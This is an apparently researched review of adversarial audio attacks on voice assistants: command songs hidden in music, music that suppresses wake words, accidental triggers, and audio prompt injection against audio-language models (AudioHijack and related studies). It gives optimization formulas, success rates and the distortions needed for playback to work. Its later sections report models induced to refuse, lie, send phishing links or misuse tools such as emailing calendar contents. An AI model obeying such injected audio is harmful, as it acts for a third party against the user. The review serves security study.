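Mixing an ordinary spoken command into a song is a much simpler attack. If it worked as well, the elaborate search would be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks in July 2019, with the loudspeaker 5 to 15 centimetres from the device and the sound at about 70 dB. They played each version of eight commands ten times.

The researchers made two sets of simple mixes, keeping the synthesized voice at a fixed volume and adjusting the song's. In one set, they chose the song's volume so that the mix would trigger the device about as often as the altered song did. In the other, they chose it so that the mix had the same signal-to-noise ratio as the altered song, counting the voice as the noise.

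| Device and command | Mix matched for success: result and SNR | Mix matched for SNR: result | Altered song: result and SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant, "take a picture" | 6 of 10 at 7.2 dB | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 at 6.5 dB |
| Google Assistant, "navigate to my home" | 3 of 10 at 4.1 dB | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 at 12.0 dB |
| Google Home, "turn off the light" | 6 of 10 at 4.1 dB | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 at 10.7 dB |
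| Google Home, "play music" | 2 of 10 at 4.5 dB | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 at 11.6 dB |
| Cortana, "open the website" | 6 of 10 at 0.2 dB | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 at 12.0 dB |
| Cortana, "make it warmer" | 9 of 10 at 3.4 dB | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 at 9.3 dB |
| Echo, "turn off the computer" | 6 of 10 at 3.4 dB | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 at 14.3 dB |
| Echo, "call my wife" | 4 of 10 at −0.8 dB | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 at 10.9 dB |

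For seven of the eight commands, simply mixing a voice into the song matched the altered song's success only at an SNR 6 to 12 dB lower, which means the voice had 4 to 15 times the power of the computed perturbation, relative to the song. When Chen and colleagues mixed in the voice at the altered song's SNR, the device never carried out the command. This is good evidence that the search finds a way to produce the command with less added power than a voice needs.

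The exception is "Take a picture", which worked nine times in ten in the simple mix but only five times in ten in the altered song at the same SNR. The search still hid the command better, since 60% of listeners could identify it in the simple mix and none could in the altered song.

The comparison also included songs made with the earlier method of Yuan and colleagues. No device carried out a command in any of the 80 plays of these songs, though parts of them occasionally woke a Google device, and an assistant already awake sometimes recognized part of a command. The synthesized voice without music worked every time, so the devices could recognize the commands reliably at that distance, and the music accounts for much of the difficulty.

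### Choosing the song

The main results come from only five songs. Chen and colleagues started with ten soft and popular songs from the earlier Kaldi study, leaving out rock and rap because they are noisier. All ten could carry the two test commands as files, but the researchers dropped five in which the changes were easier to hear. They reported that at least two of the remaining songs worked for each command on each target, which contradicts their report that they found no working song for one Google Home command.

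To see how common suitable songs are, Chen and colleagues took a few seconds from the middle of each song in the Billboard Top 100 for one week in November 2018. They tried to hide four commands in each clip, two for Microsoft's online service and two for Google's. Between 56 and 60 songs worked as audio files for each command, but the test did not cover playback or an assistant's response. They noticed that the songs that worked better had similar distributions of energy across pitch and time, and suggested that an attacker could choose songs systematically.

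*Hearing Without Noticing?*, a later paper on black-box attacks, argues that earlier attacks on secret models were not stealthy enough when played aloud. It presents an algorithm for choosing the music. It also measures how likely the perturbation is to attract a listener's attention, rather than following the usual aim of making it as small as possible. Its tests cover five commercial recognition services and three voice assistants.

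### Attacks that learn less from the target

Devil's Whisper needs a new local model for each target, and training that model depends on an online service that answers many queries. Later researchers tried to reduce this dependence. *KenKu* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) compares its attack with Devil's Whisper and with NI-Occam, which Baolin Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2021.

Occam, the companion to NI-Occam, attacks online services using only their final decisions, without confidence scores. Because these decisions provide no gradient, Occam divides the search into smaller problems and solves them together. It achieved a 100% success rate at an average SNR of 14.2 dB against speech transcription and speaker identification services from six companies, including Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. These tests used audio files, not loudspeaker playback.

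NI-Occam, the version for playing aloud, is "non-interactive" (NI), meaning it sends no queries to the target. It combines the usual search with model inversion, which works backwards from a model's output to the kind of input that would produce it. Like Devil's Whisper, it uses Kaldi's internal labels as the goal, but it adds randomness at the start of each step and does not train a separate imitation of each target. According to Wu and colleagues, it used the same kind of song clips as Devil's Whisper.

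KenKu removes the recognizer from the search altogether. It compares acoustic features directly. With x for the song, δ for the perturbation, v for a synthesized recording of the command and M for the function that computes the features, the search minimizes:

‖M(x + δ) − M(v)‖₂ + λ · ‖δ‖₂

The first term is small when the altered song has nearly the same features as the spoken command. The second is the usual penalty on the size of the perturbation, weighted by λ. The computation uses no neural network, so each song takes about 30 seconds. On the same computer, Wu and colleagues needed about 30 minutes for NI-Occam and an hour for Devil's Whisper. KenKu still uses some of the target's output, because the researchers adjust λ for each recognizer in a small trial and then test the finished songs.

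Wu and colleagues tested all three attacks with the same ten commands and the five songs from Devil's Whisper. They submitted the altered songs as files to services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFLYTEK. KenKu succeeded in all 50 cases, Devil's Whisper in 35 and NI-Occam in 12. Devil's Whisper did best on Google and Microsoft, with nine of ten on each, and worst on Alibaba, with four. Testing with files put NI-Occam at somewhat of a disadvantage, since it was designed for playback over loudspeakers. KenKu's perturbations were also the faintest relative to the music, with an average SNR of 12.0 dB, compared with 9.2 dB for Devil's Whisper and 9.7 dB for NI-Occam.

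All three attacks were less successful over the air. Wu and colleagues played the songs from a laptop to an iPhone 12 running Siri, Google Assistant and the Alexa app, in a quiet room of about 10 square metres. They counted a command as successful if the assistant recognized it within three plays. At 30 centimetres, KenKu succeeded in 50% of cases, Devil's Whisper in 40% and NI-Occam in 27%. KenKu's success rate was 60% at 10 centimetres and 17% at 1 metre.

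They repeated the KenKu test with 60 commands, without adjusting the attack for each one. As files, the songs worked for 96.7% to 100% of the commands, depending on the service. The over-the-air results fell with distance on every assistant:

| Distance | Siri | Google Assistant | Alexa app | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 40 of 60 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 | 56% |
| 30 cm | 32 of 60 | 28 of 60 | 18 of 60 | 43% |
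| 50 cm | 15 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 21% |
| 1 m | 10 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 13% |

A likely reason for the fall is that KenKu's formula doesn't account for echoes or loudspeaker noise. Wu and colleagues relied on the features being robust to noise, which may not be enough at longer distances. Having to preserve the song also makes the attack less successful. KenKu can instead produce commands that sound like noise, and these succeeded in every case at 10 centimetres and in 27% of cases at 1 metre.

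In KenKu's tests, the researchers activated each assistant by pressing a button instead of using a wake word, because wake-word detectors often check for the owner's voice. This made the attack easier in one respect than Devil's Whisper, whose songs also had to wake most of the devices.

In another respect they are harder, because three plays give a song fewer chances than 30. If plays are independent, the two rules treat the same song very differently:

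| Playback success rate of the song | Chance of at least two successes in 30 plays | Chance of at least one success in three plays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45% | 14% |
| 10% | 82% | 27% |
| 33% | over 99% | 70% |
| 50% | over 99% | 88% |

The stricter rule explains part of the gap between the 98% that Chen and colleagues reported and the 40% that Wu and colleagues measured for the same attack. Applying the three-play rule to the playback rates from 2019 gives an expected success rate of about 80% on the four real assistants. For the rest of the gap, Wu and colleagues point to software updates and the quality of the loudspeaker and microphone. They also had to leave out filtering by confidence score, because the services had begun to hide the scores.

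Interest has continued in attacks that send no queries to the target. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) describes earlier black-box methods as relying on such queries.

### The dispute over transfer

Abdullah and colleagues concluded in 2020 that audio made by gradient descent almost never transfers between recognizers, and several results on commercial systems support this conclusion. Wu and colleagues made songs with the attack Carlini and Wagner designed for DeepSpeech. The songs all worked on DeepSpeech but failed on all five online services. Transfer could also vary widely between one company's models. The songs that Chen and colleagues computed using only Kaldi worked for all ten commands on Google's model for phone calls, but for none on its model for voice commands and searches.

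The success of Devil's Whisper is consistent with this. Devil's Whisper trained its small model on the target's answers, tested candidate songs on the target's service and kept those that worked. Abdullah and colleagues addressed how often a given piece of audio transfers, but an attacker who can test many candidates needs only one success per command, so a low transfer rate is a much smaller obstacle.

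KenKu is stronger evidence against the idea that transfer is rare. Wu and colleagues tested how often one song could fool at least four recognizers at once, and KenKu succeeded for all ten commands on every target. Devil's Whisper succeeded in 30% of cases, although it had fooled the intended target alone in 70%. KenKu's songs also worked on four open-source recognizers, some of which compute their acoustic features differently or learn them with a neural network.

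These results fit the 2021 reply by Chen, Zhang and colleagues to Abdullah's group, which said that the earlier audio had contained too weak a trace of the phrase. KenKu's search does not use a recognizer, so it cannot exploit the quirks of a particular one and can succeed only by giving the song the features of the spoken command. Those features matter more than the total strength of the perturbation, since KenKu's perturbations were fainter on average than those of Devil's Whisper. The finding of Abdullah and colleagues therefore probably does not extend to audio built from features that many recognizers share.

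Transfer matters most when the attacker has no service to test on. Apple offered none, so Chen and colleagues took songs made for the Google, Microsoft and Amazon systems, removed the wake words, and tried them on Siri after a person had woken it by voice. Siri recognized the hidden commands in all seven songs in January 2019, but the songs had stopped working by July.

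## Experiments with music and wake-word detectors

A wake-word detector can miss the wake word when someone says it, or respond when nobody has said it. Music that causes misses disables the assistant, and if music causes a false activation, the assistant could then accept a hidden command.

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) accessed the internal software of a first-generation Amazon Echo to study what makes it wake. They found that its detector gives each sound a score between 0 and 1. The Echo wakes and begins streaming audio to Amazon if the score is above 0.57. If the score is between 0.1 and 0.57, it registers a near miss and sends no audio. The threshold for waking drops to 0.43 while the Echo is playing music or handling a call.

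To disable the Echo, music only has to lower the score of a spoken "Alexa" below the threshold. The device then sends nothing to the cloud, so Amazon's second check there makes no difference. To wake the Echo, a sound has to resemble one particular phrase closely enough to score above the threshold, and then pass the cloud check.

### Music that makes an Echo miss its wake word

Li, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Music*, first tried several published kinds of adversarial audio on Alexa and Siri, which still transcribed speech correctly. They then targeted the wake-word detector, which has to be small enough to run on the device. Citing a keynote talk at an Alexa event, they add that Amazon updates the detector much less often than its cloud recognizers, so an attack on it should keep working for longer.

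Li and colleagues built their own version of the detector from the design Amazon's researchers had published. It is a neural network that detects the sequence of phonemes in "Alexa". They trained it on large public collections of speech, then adapted it with 100 recordings of the wake word from ten people, which they expanded to 2,000 samples by varying the speed, tempo and volume. They call the attack "gray-box" because they knew the target's general design but not its parameters.

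They composed new music instead of altering a song. A standard algorithm, Karplus–Strong, imitates a plucked string by starting with a short burst of random numbers and repeatedly averaging neighbouring samples, so that the sound rings and fades:

y[n] = γ · (y[n−D] + y[n−D+1]) / 2

Here y is the sound wave, D is the number of samples in one cycle of the note, and γ controls how fast the note dies away. The search could change the pitch and volume of each note but not its length, so the result was always a series of guitar-like notes. It looked for the notes, θ, that maximize:

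the average over x and t of L(f(t(x + δ_θ)), y) − α · M(x, δ_θ)

The recording x may contain the wake word, the label y marks whether it does, δ_θ is the music, and t simulates the echoes of a room. L is the error of the detector f. M, weighted by α, penalizes music that is too loud for the speech to mask. This search maximizes the detector's error and accepts any wrong answer, whereas a search for a command song minimizes the error for a chosen phrase. When Li and colleagues left out the simulated rooms, the music lost its effect.

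The researchers tested the music in a home. A man and a woman said "Alexa" at an average of 70 dBA (decibels adjusted for the sensitivity of human hearing) while a MacBook Pro played the music at 40 to 70 dBA.

Their main measure, the F1 score, combines precision (the share of activations that followed a real wake word) and recall (the share of spoken wake words that activated the detector).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

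| Detector, tested over the air | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation, no music | 96% | 91% | 93.4% |
| Real Alexa, no music | 93% | 92% | 92.5% |
| Emulation, with the music | 12% | 9% | 11.0% |
| Real Alexa, with the music | 11% | 10% | 11.0% |

Li and colleagues also used the two rows without music to validate the emulation, which was about as accurate as the real detector on 100 samples. But two detectors can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. Amazon has not published its detector's false-alarm rate, so Li and colleagues could not compare false-alarm rates. Music computed on the emulation also worked on the Echo, which is better evidence that the emulation was close enough.

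The precision figures are hard to explain. If the 100 samples all contained the wake word, a recall of 10% means the Echo detected ten. A precision of 11% would then mean about 80 false activations, yet Li and colleagues write that false positives were relatively uncommon. With no false activations, precision would be 100% and F1 about 18%. The drop is large either way, but recall is the safer figure.

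Li and colleagues also varied the positions of the laptop and the person speaking. Adding up their results for nine positions of the speaker, with ten utterances at each, shows how often the Echo still responded:

| Loudness of the music | Laptop 1.4 m from the Echo | 1.9 m | 2.3 m | All distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 dBA | 0 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 14 of 90 | 7% |
| 60 dBA | 0 of 90 | 10 of 90 | 17 of 90 | 10% |
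| 50 dBA | 15 of 90 | 22 of 90 | 25 of 90 | 23% |
| 40 dBA | 33 of 90 | 35 of 90 | 39 of 90 | 40% |

The recall of 10% therefore matches the louder music. With the quietest music, 30 dB below the voice or about a thousandth of its power, the Echo responded about four times as often but still missed 60% of wake words. Li and colleagues found that music below 40 dBA was ineffective.

The music's timing also mattered. With the laptop playing at 70 dBA from 2.3 metres away, the Echo never responded when the music began a second before the wake word. It always responded when the music began a second after, because the person had already finished saying "Alexa". When the music played continuously, the Echo responded four times in 90, compared with 14 in 90 at the same distance and loudness in the main test, so results varied somewhat between sessions.

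### Ordinary music as a control

To test whether any music would make a voice harder to hear, Li and colleagues played other sounds at the same distance and loudness. The Echo responded 89 of 90 times over popular guitar pieces from YouTube, 89 times over random music from the same synthesizer, and 86 times over random single notes. Neither loudness nor the synthetic guitar sound can explain the misses, so the choice of notes must matter.

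The controls do not show how the notes work. The notes may exploit a weakness peculiar to this kind of neural network, or they may simply put their energy at the pitches that distinguish "Alexa" from other words. Random notes at equal loudness would rarely match those pitches.

Three reviewers assessed *Adversarial Music* (2019) for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which published their comments. One had asked for the comparison with other music from the same synthesizer and welcomed the added experiment. The same reviewer also suggested searching for the loudest music that interferes least, to show how much the interference depends on the particular notes. The published paper does not include this test.

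Another reviewer called disabling an assistant a rather "low-stakes" attack, because it cannot invade anyone's privacy or carry out a command. This reviewer also thought disabling one might be technically more interesting than waking it, which anyone can do by playing a recording of the wake word. Hiding the wake word in music is much harder than playing it openly, however, and nothing in *Adversarial Music* suggests that the method could do it. The reviewer suspected that Li and colleagues had originally aimed for both kinds of error and later decided to emphasize misses.

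Li and colleagues saw more serious risks, including distraction while driving and malicious control of smart devices. An assistant that stops responding might well distract a driver, but the attack doesn't give anyone control of a device. The third reviewer, a guitarist, doubted that many people would choose to listen to the music, which sounded more like steel drums than a guitar and was quite loud. Li and colleagues call the music inconspicuous but report no listening test.

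### Waking a device with a song

The songs that Chen and colleagues played to commercial devices contained both the wake word and the command, so every successful attack began with a false activation. The success rates do not measure how often a song woke the device but the command failed.

A song might be able to activate a smart speaker without containing its exact wake word. In *FakeWake* (2021), researchers generated 965 "fuzzy words", innocent-sounding words that a detector mistakes for its wake word, and tested them on eight smart speakers. They played each word ten times from 20 centimetres away in a quiet laboratory. They describe hiding such words in music or video as an attacker's goal, but a test in a quiet room does not show whether a detector would still respond to the words while music is playing.

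Schönherr and colleagues searched for similar words with a formula for how far a word's pronunciation is from the wake word:

distance = (s · S + d · D + i · I) ÷ N

S, D and I are the numbers of phoneme substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn one word into the other, N is the total number of phonemes, and s, d and i are weights. In a more precise version, the weights also depend on the phonemes involved, because replacing one vowel with another usually matters less than replacing it with a consonant.

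Schönherr and colleagues played 50,000 English words in ten synthetic voices and recorded which ones woke a device. Of the 100 words closest to each wake word by the more precise measure, 32 worked for "Computer", 24 for "Alexa" and five for "Hey Siri". Short phrases from recorded dinner conversations also woke devices, including "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon" and "my cereal" for "Hey Siri". They suggested combining such triggers with adversarial examples to wake a speaker inconspicuously, but did not test the combination.

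*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) reports new tests of fuzzy words in a synthesized male voice. The most effective words woke devices every time for "Alexa", "Hey Google" and "Hey Siri", and 70% of the time for "Hi Bixby", the wake phrase of Samsung's assistant. Because these results cover only the most effective words, they give little indication of how common such words are. The successful words also sounded so much like the real wake word that a person might mistake them for it, so fuzzy words may be less discreet than they seem.

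Some detectors respond to less similar words too. *LeakyPick* (2020) identified 89 words that reliably woke an Echo Dot set to "Alexa". In a simplified phonetic spelling, 52 of them were at least three changes away from "Alexa". According to VentureBeat's *Researchers identify 89 words that accidentally trigger Alexa to record*, all 89 caused the device to stream audio to Amazon, and the company said in a statement that such activations were rare.

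### Accidental triggers from television and other audio

Television and radio can wake a device accidentally. To measure how often this happens, Schönherr and colleagues placed 11 smart speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber. Light sensors on each device detected when it lit up. The researchers played 24-hour samples from five television series, four news programmes and four collections of recorded speech, each sample twice. They then replayed ten seconds around each apparent trigger ten times, and excluded cases where someone had said the wake word or a related word.

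| Wake word | Accidental triggers in 312 hours of English audio | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cortana / Hey Cortana | 198 | 1.6 hours |
| Alexa | 100 | 3.1 hours |
| Computer | 80 | 3.9 hours |
| Amazon | 67 | 4.7 hours |
| Echo | 43 | 7.3 hours |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 14 hours |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 35 hours |

The intervals are measured in hours of different material, not counting the second play. Typical mistakes included "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "OK, cool" for "OK Google". The cloud check also accepted about half of the triggers, though the share varied by wake word and was only eight of 197 for Cortana.

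In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of 12 television series to seven smart speakers, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. In the worst case, they observed 0.95 false activations per hour. Many of the words that triggered the speakers did not clearly resemble the wake word.

The two studies differ on whether accidental triggers repeat. Dubois and colleagues found that most did not recur when they played the same material again. Schönherr and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the triggers on Amazon and Google speakers woke the device in at least four of ten replays. However, they counted a trigger only if it recurred at least once in those replays, which excluded any that happened a single time. The same recording reaches the detector slightly differently on each play, because the device divides the sound into frames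 at different points and the background noise changes. A sound near the threshold can therefore wake the device on one play and not on the next.

Neither study measured how often songs wake a device. About six hours of environmental noise caused no triggers in the chamber, which suggests that sound without speech is less risky, but the recordings included no music. Two triggers in the television series came from a ringing phone and a car horn, so speech is not necessary. Songs with lyrics could trigger devices more as television dialogue does, though singing and accompaniment might make accidental matches less likely.

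False activations remain a research problem. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) addresses ways to suppress them after the speech recognizer has produced a transcript.

### Telling a hidden trigger from an accident

Because devices sometimes wake on their own, an activation during an altered song does not prove that the alteration caused it. Coincidental activations become more likely with longer songs and more plays. Suppose that music caused false activations at the highest rate Dubois and colleagues found, 0.95 per hour, and that they occurred at random. Thirty plays of a ten-second clip would then have about a 0.3% chance of producing two or more false activations, compared with about 57% for thirty plays of a four-minute song.

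The average rate can also mislead for a single song, because a line that resembles the wake word may set off the device on most plays. Repeating only the altered version would make these accidental activations look more like an effect of the alteration. A better test also plays the original song, with the same loudspeaker, position, volume and number of plays. For missed wake words, the equivalent comparison is a wake word spoken over ordinary music, which Li and colleagues included.

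If an altered song woke a device twice in 30 plays and the original never woke it in 30, that would be weak evidence that the alteration had an effect. Two activations distributed at random among the 60 plays would both fall in the altered group about 25% of the time. A result of 16 in 30 against zero in 30 would leave little doubt about the effect.

A completed command is much stronger evidence of a successful attack than an activation, because the assistant also has to transcribe a specific instruction. A sound mistaken for "Alexa" would not turn off a light unless the sounds after it were also mistaken for that request. Chen and colleagues also tested simple mixes of song and voice at the same signal-to-noise ratio as their altered songs. These mixes are a partial control, and seven of the eight never triggered the command. Accidental triggers therefore probably don't explain their main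 results, but they could well explain the results of an experiment that counts the device's indicator light coming on as a success.

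## Experiments on assistants built on audio-language models

A hidden command for an older assistant had to produce a particular transcript, but an audio-language model doesn't need a transcript. It turns sound into numbers and processes them together with the user's request and any instructions from the company running the assistant. It then generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model has access to tools, its reply can include a tool call, such as a request to send an email.

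An attacker can therefore target the reply instead of the transcript. If a user uploads a song and asks which instruments are playing, an altered song could make the model reply that the recording is empty, or search the web for something unrelated. No speech recognizer has to transcribe the song as a command, and the user's question can reach the model unchanged. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because a third party plants instructions in material that the model processes for someone else.

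Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of assistants of this kind, treat such attacks as failures of authority. The assistant estimates who produced a sound, ŝ, and whom it was addressed to, d̂. A policy P then decides whether to allow an operation u in the context c:

â = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c)

Security fails when the assistant allows an operation (â = 1) that it would have refused under the same policy if it had known the true source and addressee. Commands in a song have no authority, so even a perfect transcript would not be enough to decide whether the assistant should act.

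### How AudioHijack works

The most detailed study of hidden instructions for these models is AudioHijack, which Meng Chen and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026. They are a different group from the one that wrote Devil's Whisper. They assume the attacker can alter a recording but cannot see or change what the user asks about it. They also assume the attacker knows the model's parameters, which is realistic for the many models whose makers publish them.

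Chen and colleagues considered mixing a spoken instruction into the recording, but people can hear it, and some models do not follow spoken instructions. They also considered giving the sound the same internal representation as a written instruction, which is unreliable because models represent sound and text differently. They chose to optimize the reply itself:

minimize L(M(x̂, q), r), while keeping x̂ close to x

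Here x is the original recording, x̂ the altered one, q the user's request, M the model and r the reply the attacker wants. The loss L is small when M is likely to generate r. Each new token depends partly on the tokens before it, so a model that has begun its reply with an unauthorized instruction may then carry it out.

Some models convert sound into discrete tokens, which makes the gradient hard to compute. For each short stretch of sound, the model computes features e and replaces them with the nearest entry v in a fixed list:

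z = the k that minimizes ‖e − v_k‖

The chosen entry changes in jumps, like the numbered labels in Kaldi, so the search has no gradient to follow. To estimate one, Chen and colleagues replaced the single choice with a weighted mixture of entries, which changes smoothly. They kept the single choice when running the model forward, so the search still measured something close to the model's real behaviour.

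The attacker also has to allow for unpredictable requests. Chen and colleagues minimized the average loss over many sample requests, much as Yakura and Sakuma had averaged over many rooms. But AudioHijack's search varies only the request and does not simulate a loudspeaker, a room or a microphone.

They found that attacks often failed on new requests because the model gave too much weight to the request and too little to the recording. Language models compute these weights, known as attention, to determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The researchers added a penalty that applies whenever the average attention W on the altered recording falls below a chosen level κ:

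attention penalty = max(κ − W, 0)

Researchers used Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from Mistral, to test the effects of training on many requests and adding an attention penalty. Recordings made for a single pair of requests produced the intended behaviour for 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the behaviour. Training on many requests raised this to at least 77%. The attention penalty added 11 to 33 percentage points to the success rate of the single-pair attack, but only 1 to 14 points to that of the version with many requests, so most of the improvement came from the variety of requests.

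The last part of the method disguises the change as reverberation. The search convolves each short stretch of the recording with its own filter instead of adding a perturbation. Each filter starts as the recorded impulse response of a real room, and a penalty keeps the result close to the original recording with ordinary reverberation. AudioHijack uses room responses to make the alteration less noticeable, whereas Yakura and Sakuma used them to make their music survive playback.

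### Results on 13 open models

The 13 models had between two and nine billion parameters. They included Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, Google's Gemma-3n and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. Chen and colleagues chose six kinds of misbehaviour: replying that there is no usable audio, refusing ordinary requests, giving false information, sending phishing links, adopting a persona and misusing tools. Their target replies included a claim that ice cream improves memory and a promise to talk like a pirate.

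For the five kinds that don't involve tools, they tested ten target replies on each model. They made one altered 15-second recording for each of the 130 combinations of model and reply, and tried each recording with 100 requests that the search had not used. These 13,000 trials are good evidence that a recording can work with different requests, but because they used only 130 recordings, they are weaker evidence about how many recordings can carry an attack.

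The researchers counted how often the exact target reply appeared, and also had three commercial language models judge whether the answer showed the intended behaviour. According to these judges, average success ranged from 84% to 94% across the five kinds of misbehaviour. SpeechGPT was the exception among the models tested, at 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute its lower rate to its small vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, which gives the search fewer ways to change the model's input. The two other models that rely on discrete tokens have more than 16,300 each.

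Three of the models could call tools, and the researchers gave them web search, file download, a calendar and email. An attempt counted as a success only if the model called the right tool, in valid syntax and with the correct details. The researchers tested two versions of the target reply for the single-tool attacks, which is why the table shows ranges.

| Unauthorized action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
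|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Read the calendar, then email it | 95% | 83% | 59% |

The widely quoted success range of 79% to 96% covers all six kinds of misbehaviour, but both ends come from these tool tests, so they are averages over three models, not 13. The calendar attack, which needs two calls in a row, has the lowest average. Voxtral-Mini often prompted the user for confirmation before sending the email, which accounts for most of its failures.

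Because songs and podcasts usually last much longer than 15 seconds, Chen and colleagues altered one 15-second segment within longer recordings of company earnings calls and tried to make Gemma-3n reply that the audio was empty. Success fell from 97% in a one-minute recording to 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised it to 89%. The test covered only one model and its simplest misbehaviour, so it gives little indication of how a long recording would affect tool calls.

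### Microsoft and Mistral services

Chen and colleagues then sent altered recordings to three hosted models through their APIs. Microsoft's Azure service hosted Phi-4-Multimodal, and Mistral hosted Voxtral-Mini and the larger Voxtral-Small. For each misbehaviour, they selected 50 trials that had succeeded on an open model running on their own computers.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal on Azure | Voxtral-Mini | Voxtral-Small |
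|---|---|---|---|
| Reply that there is no usable audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| False information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Tool misuse | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The attack had a large advantage on the first two services because the researchers could develop it on the open version of the same model. They did not know exactly how the services presented tools to the models, which may explain some of the fall in success. Voxtral-Small is a harder test because it has the same audio encoder (the part that processes the sound) as Voxtral-Mini but a different and much larger language model. Chen and colleagues still consider transfer between unrelated model families insufficient, so these results do not show that a recording made for an open model would work on an unrelated closed one.

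Selecting trials that had succeeded locally also raises the measured success rates. The local version of Phi-4-Multimodal misused tools in about 85% of trials on average, and 58% of the selected successes worked again on Azure. If every local failure had also failed on Azure, the rate without selection would have been about 50%. An attacker can select recordings in this way but cannot select the user's request, which was also part of each successful trial.

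Chen and colleagues defined the tools themselves and used placeholder web and email addresses in the target replies. The tests show that the hosted models would issue unauthorized tool calls, but the researchers did not attack a finished consumer product or anyone's account.

The researchers reported the problem to Microsoft and Mistral. According to Futurism, Mistral did not respond to a request for comment from IEEE Spectrum. Microsoft thanked them and said the study had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that developers often build models into larger applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding further protection.

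Microsoft's description of the study is accurate, and an application could well block some of these attacks. Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation suggest that even a simple check before sending an email would help. But in its statement, Microsoft left that protection to developers and did not say that it had made the model itself more resistant.

### How many of the recordings were music

Chen and colleagues used collections of speech, everyday sounds and music for their main tests, but they do not report how many of the altered recordings were music or whether music worked better. A separate test of sound quality used 15 carrier recordings, five of them music, on five models.

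In that test, altered music had an average SNR of 30.1 dB, slightly higher than for speech or other sounds. Two standard methods that add a perturbation to the music reached 27.2 and 14.7 dB. Chen and colleagues conclude that music is an ideal carrier because its own reverberation hides the change.

At 30.1 dB, the measured change had about 0.1% of the music's power. However, the researchers compared the altered music with a reverberated copy, not with the original song. This leaves out the reverberation, which may be a large change to a studio recording. They used this reference only for AudioHijack, so its advantage of about 3 dB over the next-best method depends partly on that choice. The figure is also not comparable with the ratios that Yuan and colleagues measured against their original songs. No listeners took part in the study.

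### What researchers played through a loudspeaker

Chen and colleagues report no loudspeaker test of AudioHijack. The models received the altered audio directly, on the researchers' computers or through an API. This matches their main scenario, in which a user gives the assistant a recording to analyse, or the assistant fetches one from a website or message. They list tests on phones and smart speakers as future work.

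Some press accounts suggest otherwise. The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, says the signals can hijack smart speakers. Futurism asks readers to imagine a background video taking over a speaker or phone, but also explains that the attackers needed the model's parameters. Two of the six headlines that Chen and colleagues list on their page call the sounds or signals "inaudible". AudioHijack reshapes the audible recording so that the change resembles an echo, whereas "inaudible" suggests ultrasound.

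In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) played computed noise rather than music over a loudspeaker. With full access to Qwen2-Audio, they searched for noise that would make it generate a chosen text, such as "Hey Qwen" or "Hey Qwen, send money to X". When they supplied the noise as a file, the model generated the exact text every time.

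They then played noise from an HP Chromebook, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model. Its success depended on which distortions they had simulated during the search:

| Distortions simulated | Success after playback and recording |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Shifts in time | 0% |
| Shifts in time and added noise | 0% |
| Shifts in time and missing frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

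As with Kaldi and DeepSpeech, noise that worked as an audio file failed when played through a speaker until the search accounted for the effects of playback. Removing random frequency bands during the search helped most, perhaps because it kept the noise from depending on a few frequencies that the laptop or phone might not reproduce well.

Each percentage is based on ten replies that the model generated with different random settings. Sadasivan and colleagues do not report how many times they played each noise, or at what distance and volume. If all ten replies came from one recording, 100% would mean that a single playback had produced a recording that worked every time, which is much weaker evidence than ten successful playbacks. The iPhone served only as a microphone, and "Hey Qwen" was text that the model generated. No wake-word detector was running, and the model had no calendar or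 bank account to act on, as the researchers acknowledge.

They also played noise alongside 25 clips of recorded speech, this time to disrupt the model's transcription. They measured the disruption by perplexity, which is higher when a model is less certain of its text. Average perplexity was 14.1 with the computed noise, 3.0 with random noise of similar strength and 1.0 with speech alone. This setup is closer to a song playing while someone talks to an assistant, but making a model mishear a user is much easier than making it follow a chosen instruction.

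*Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) examines the harder case, where a malicious instruction overlaps with the user's own speech. Its benchmark contains 2,160 generated audio samples in eight scenarios, and the researchers recorded which tools 11 assistants tried to call in an isolated test environment. On average, the attacks succeeded 69.1% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. This extends the evidence to a major closed model, but the experiment tested instructions laid over speech, not perturbations hidden in music.

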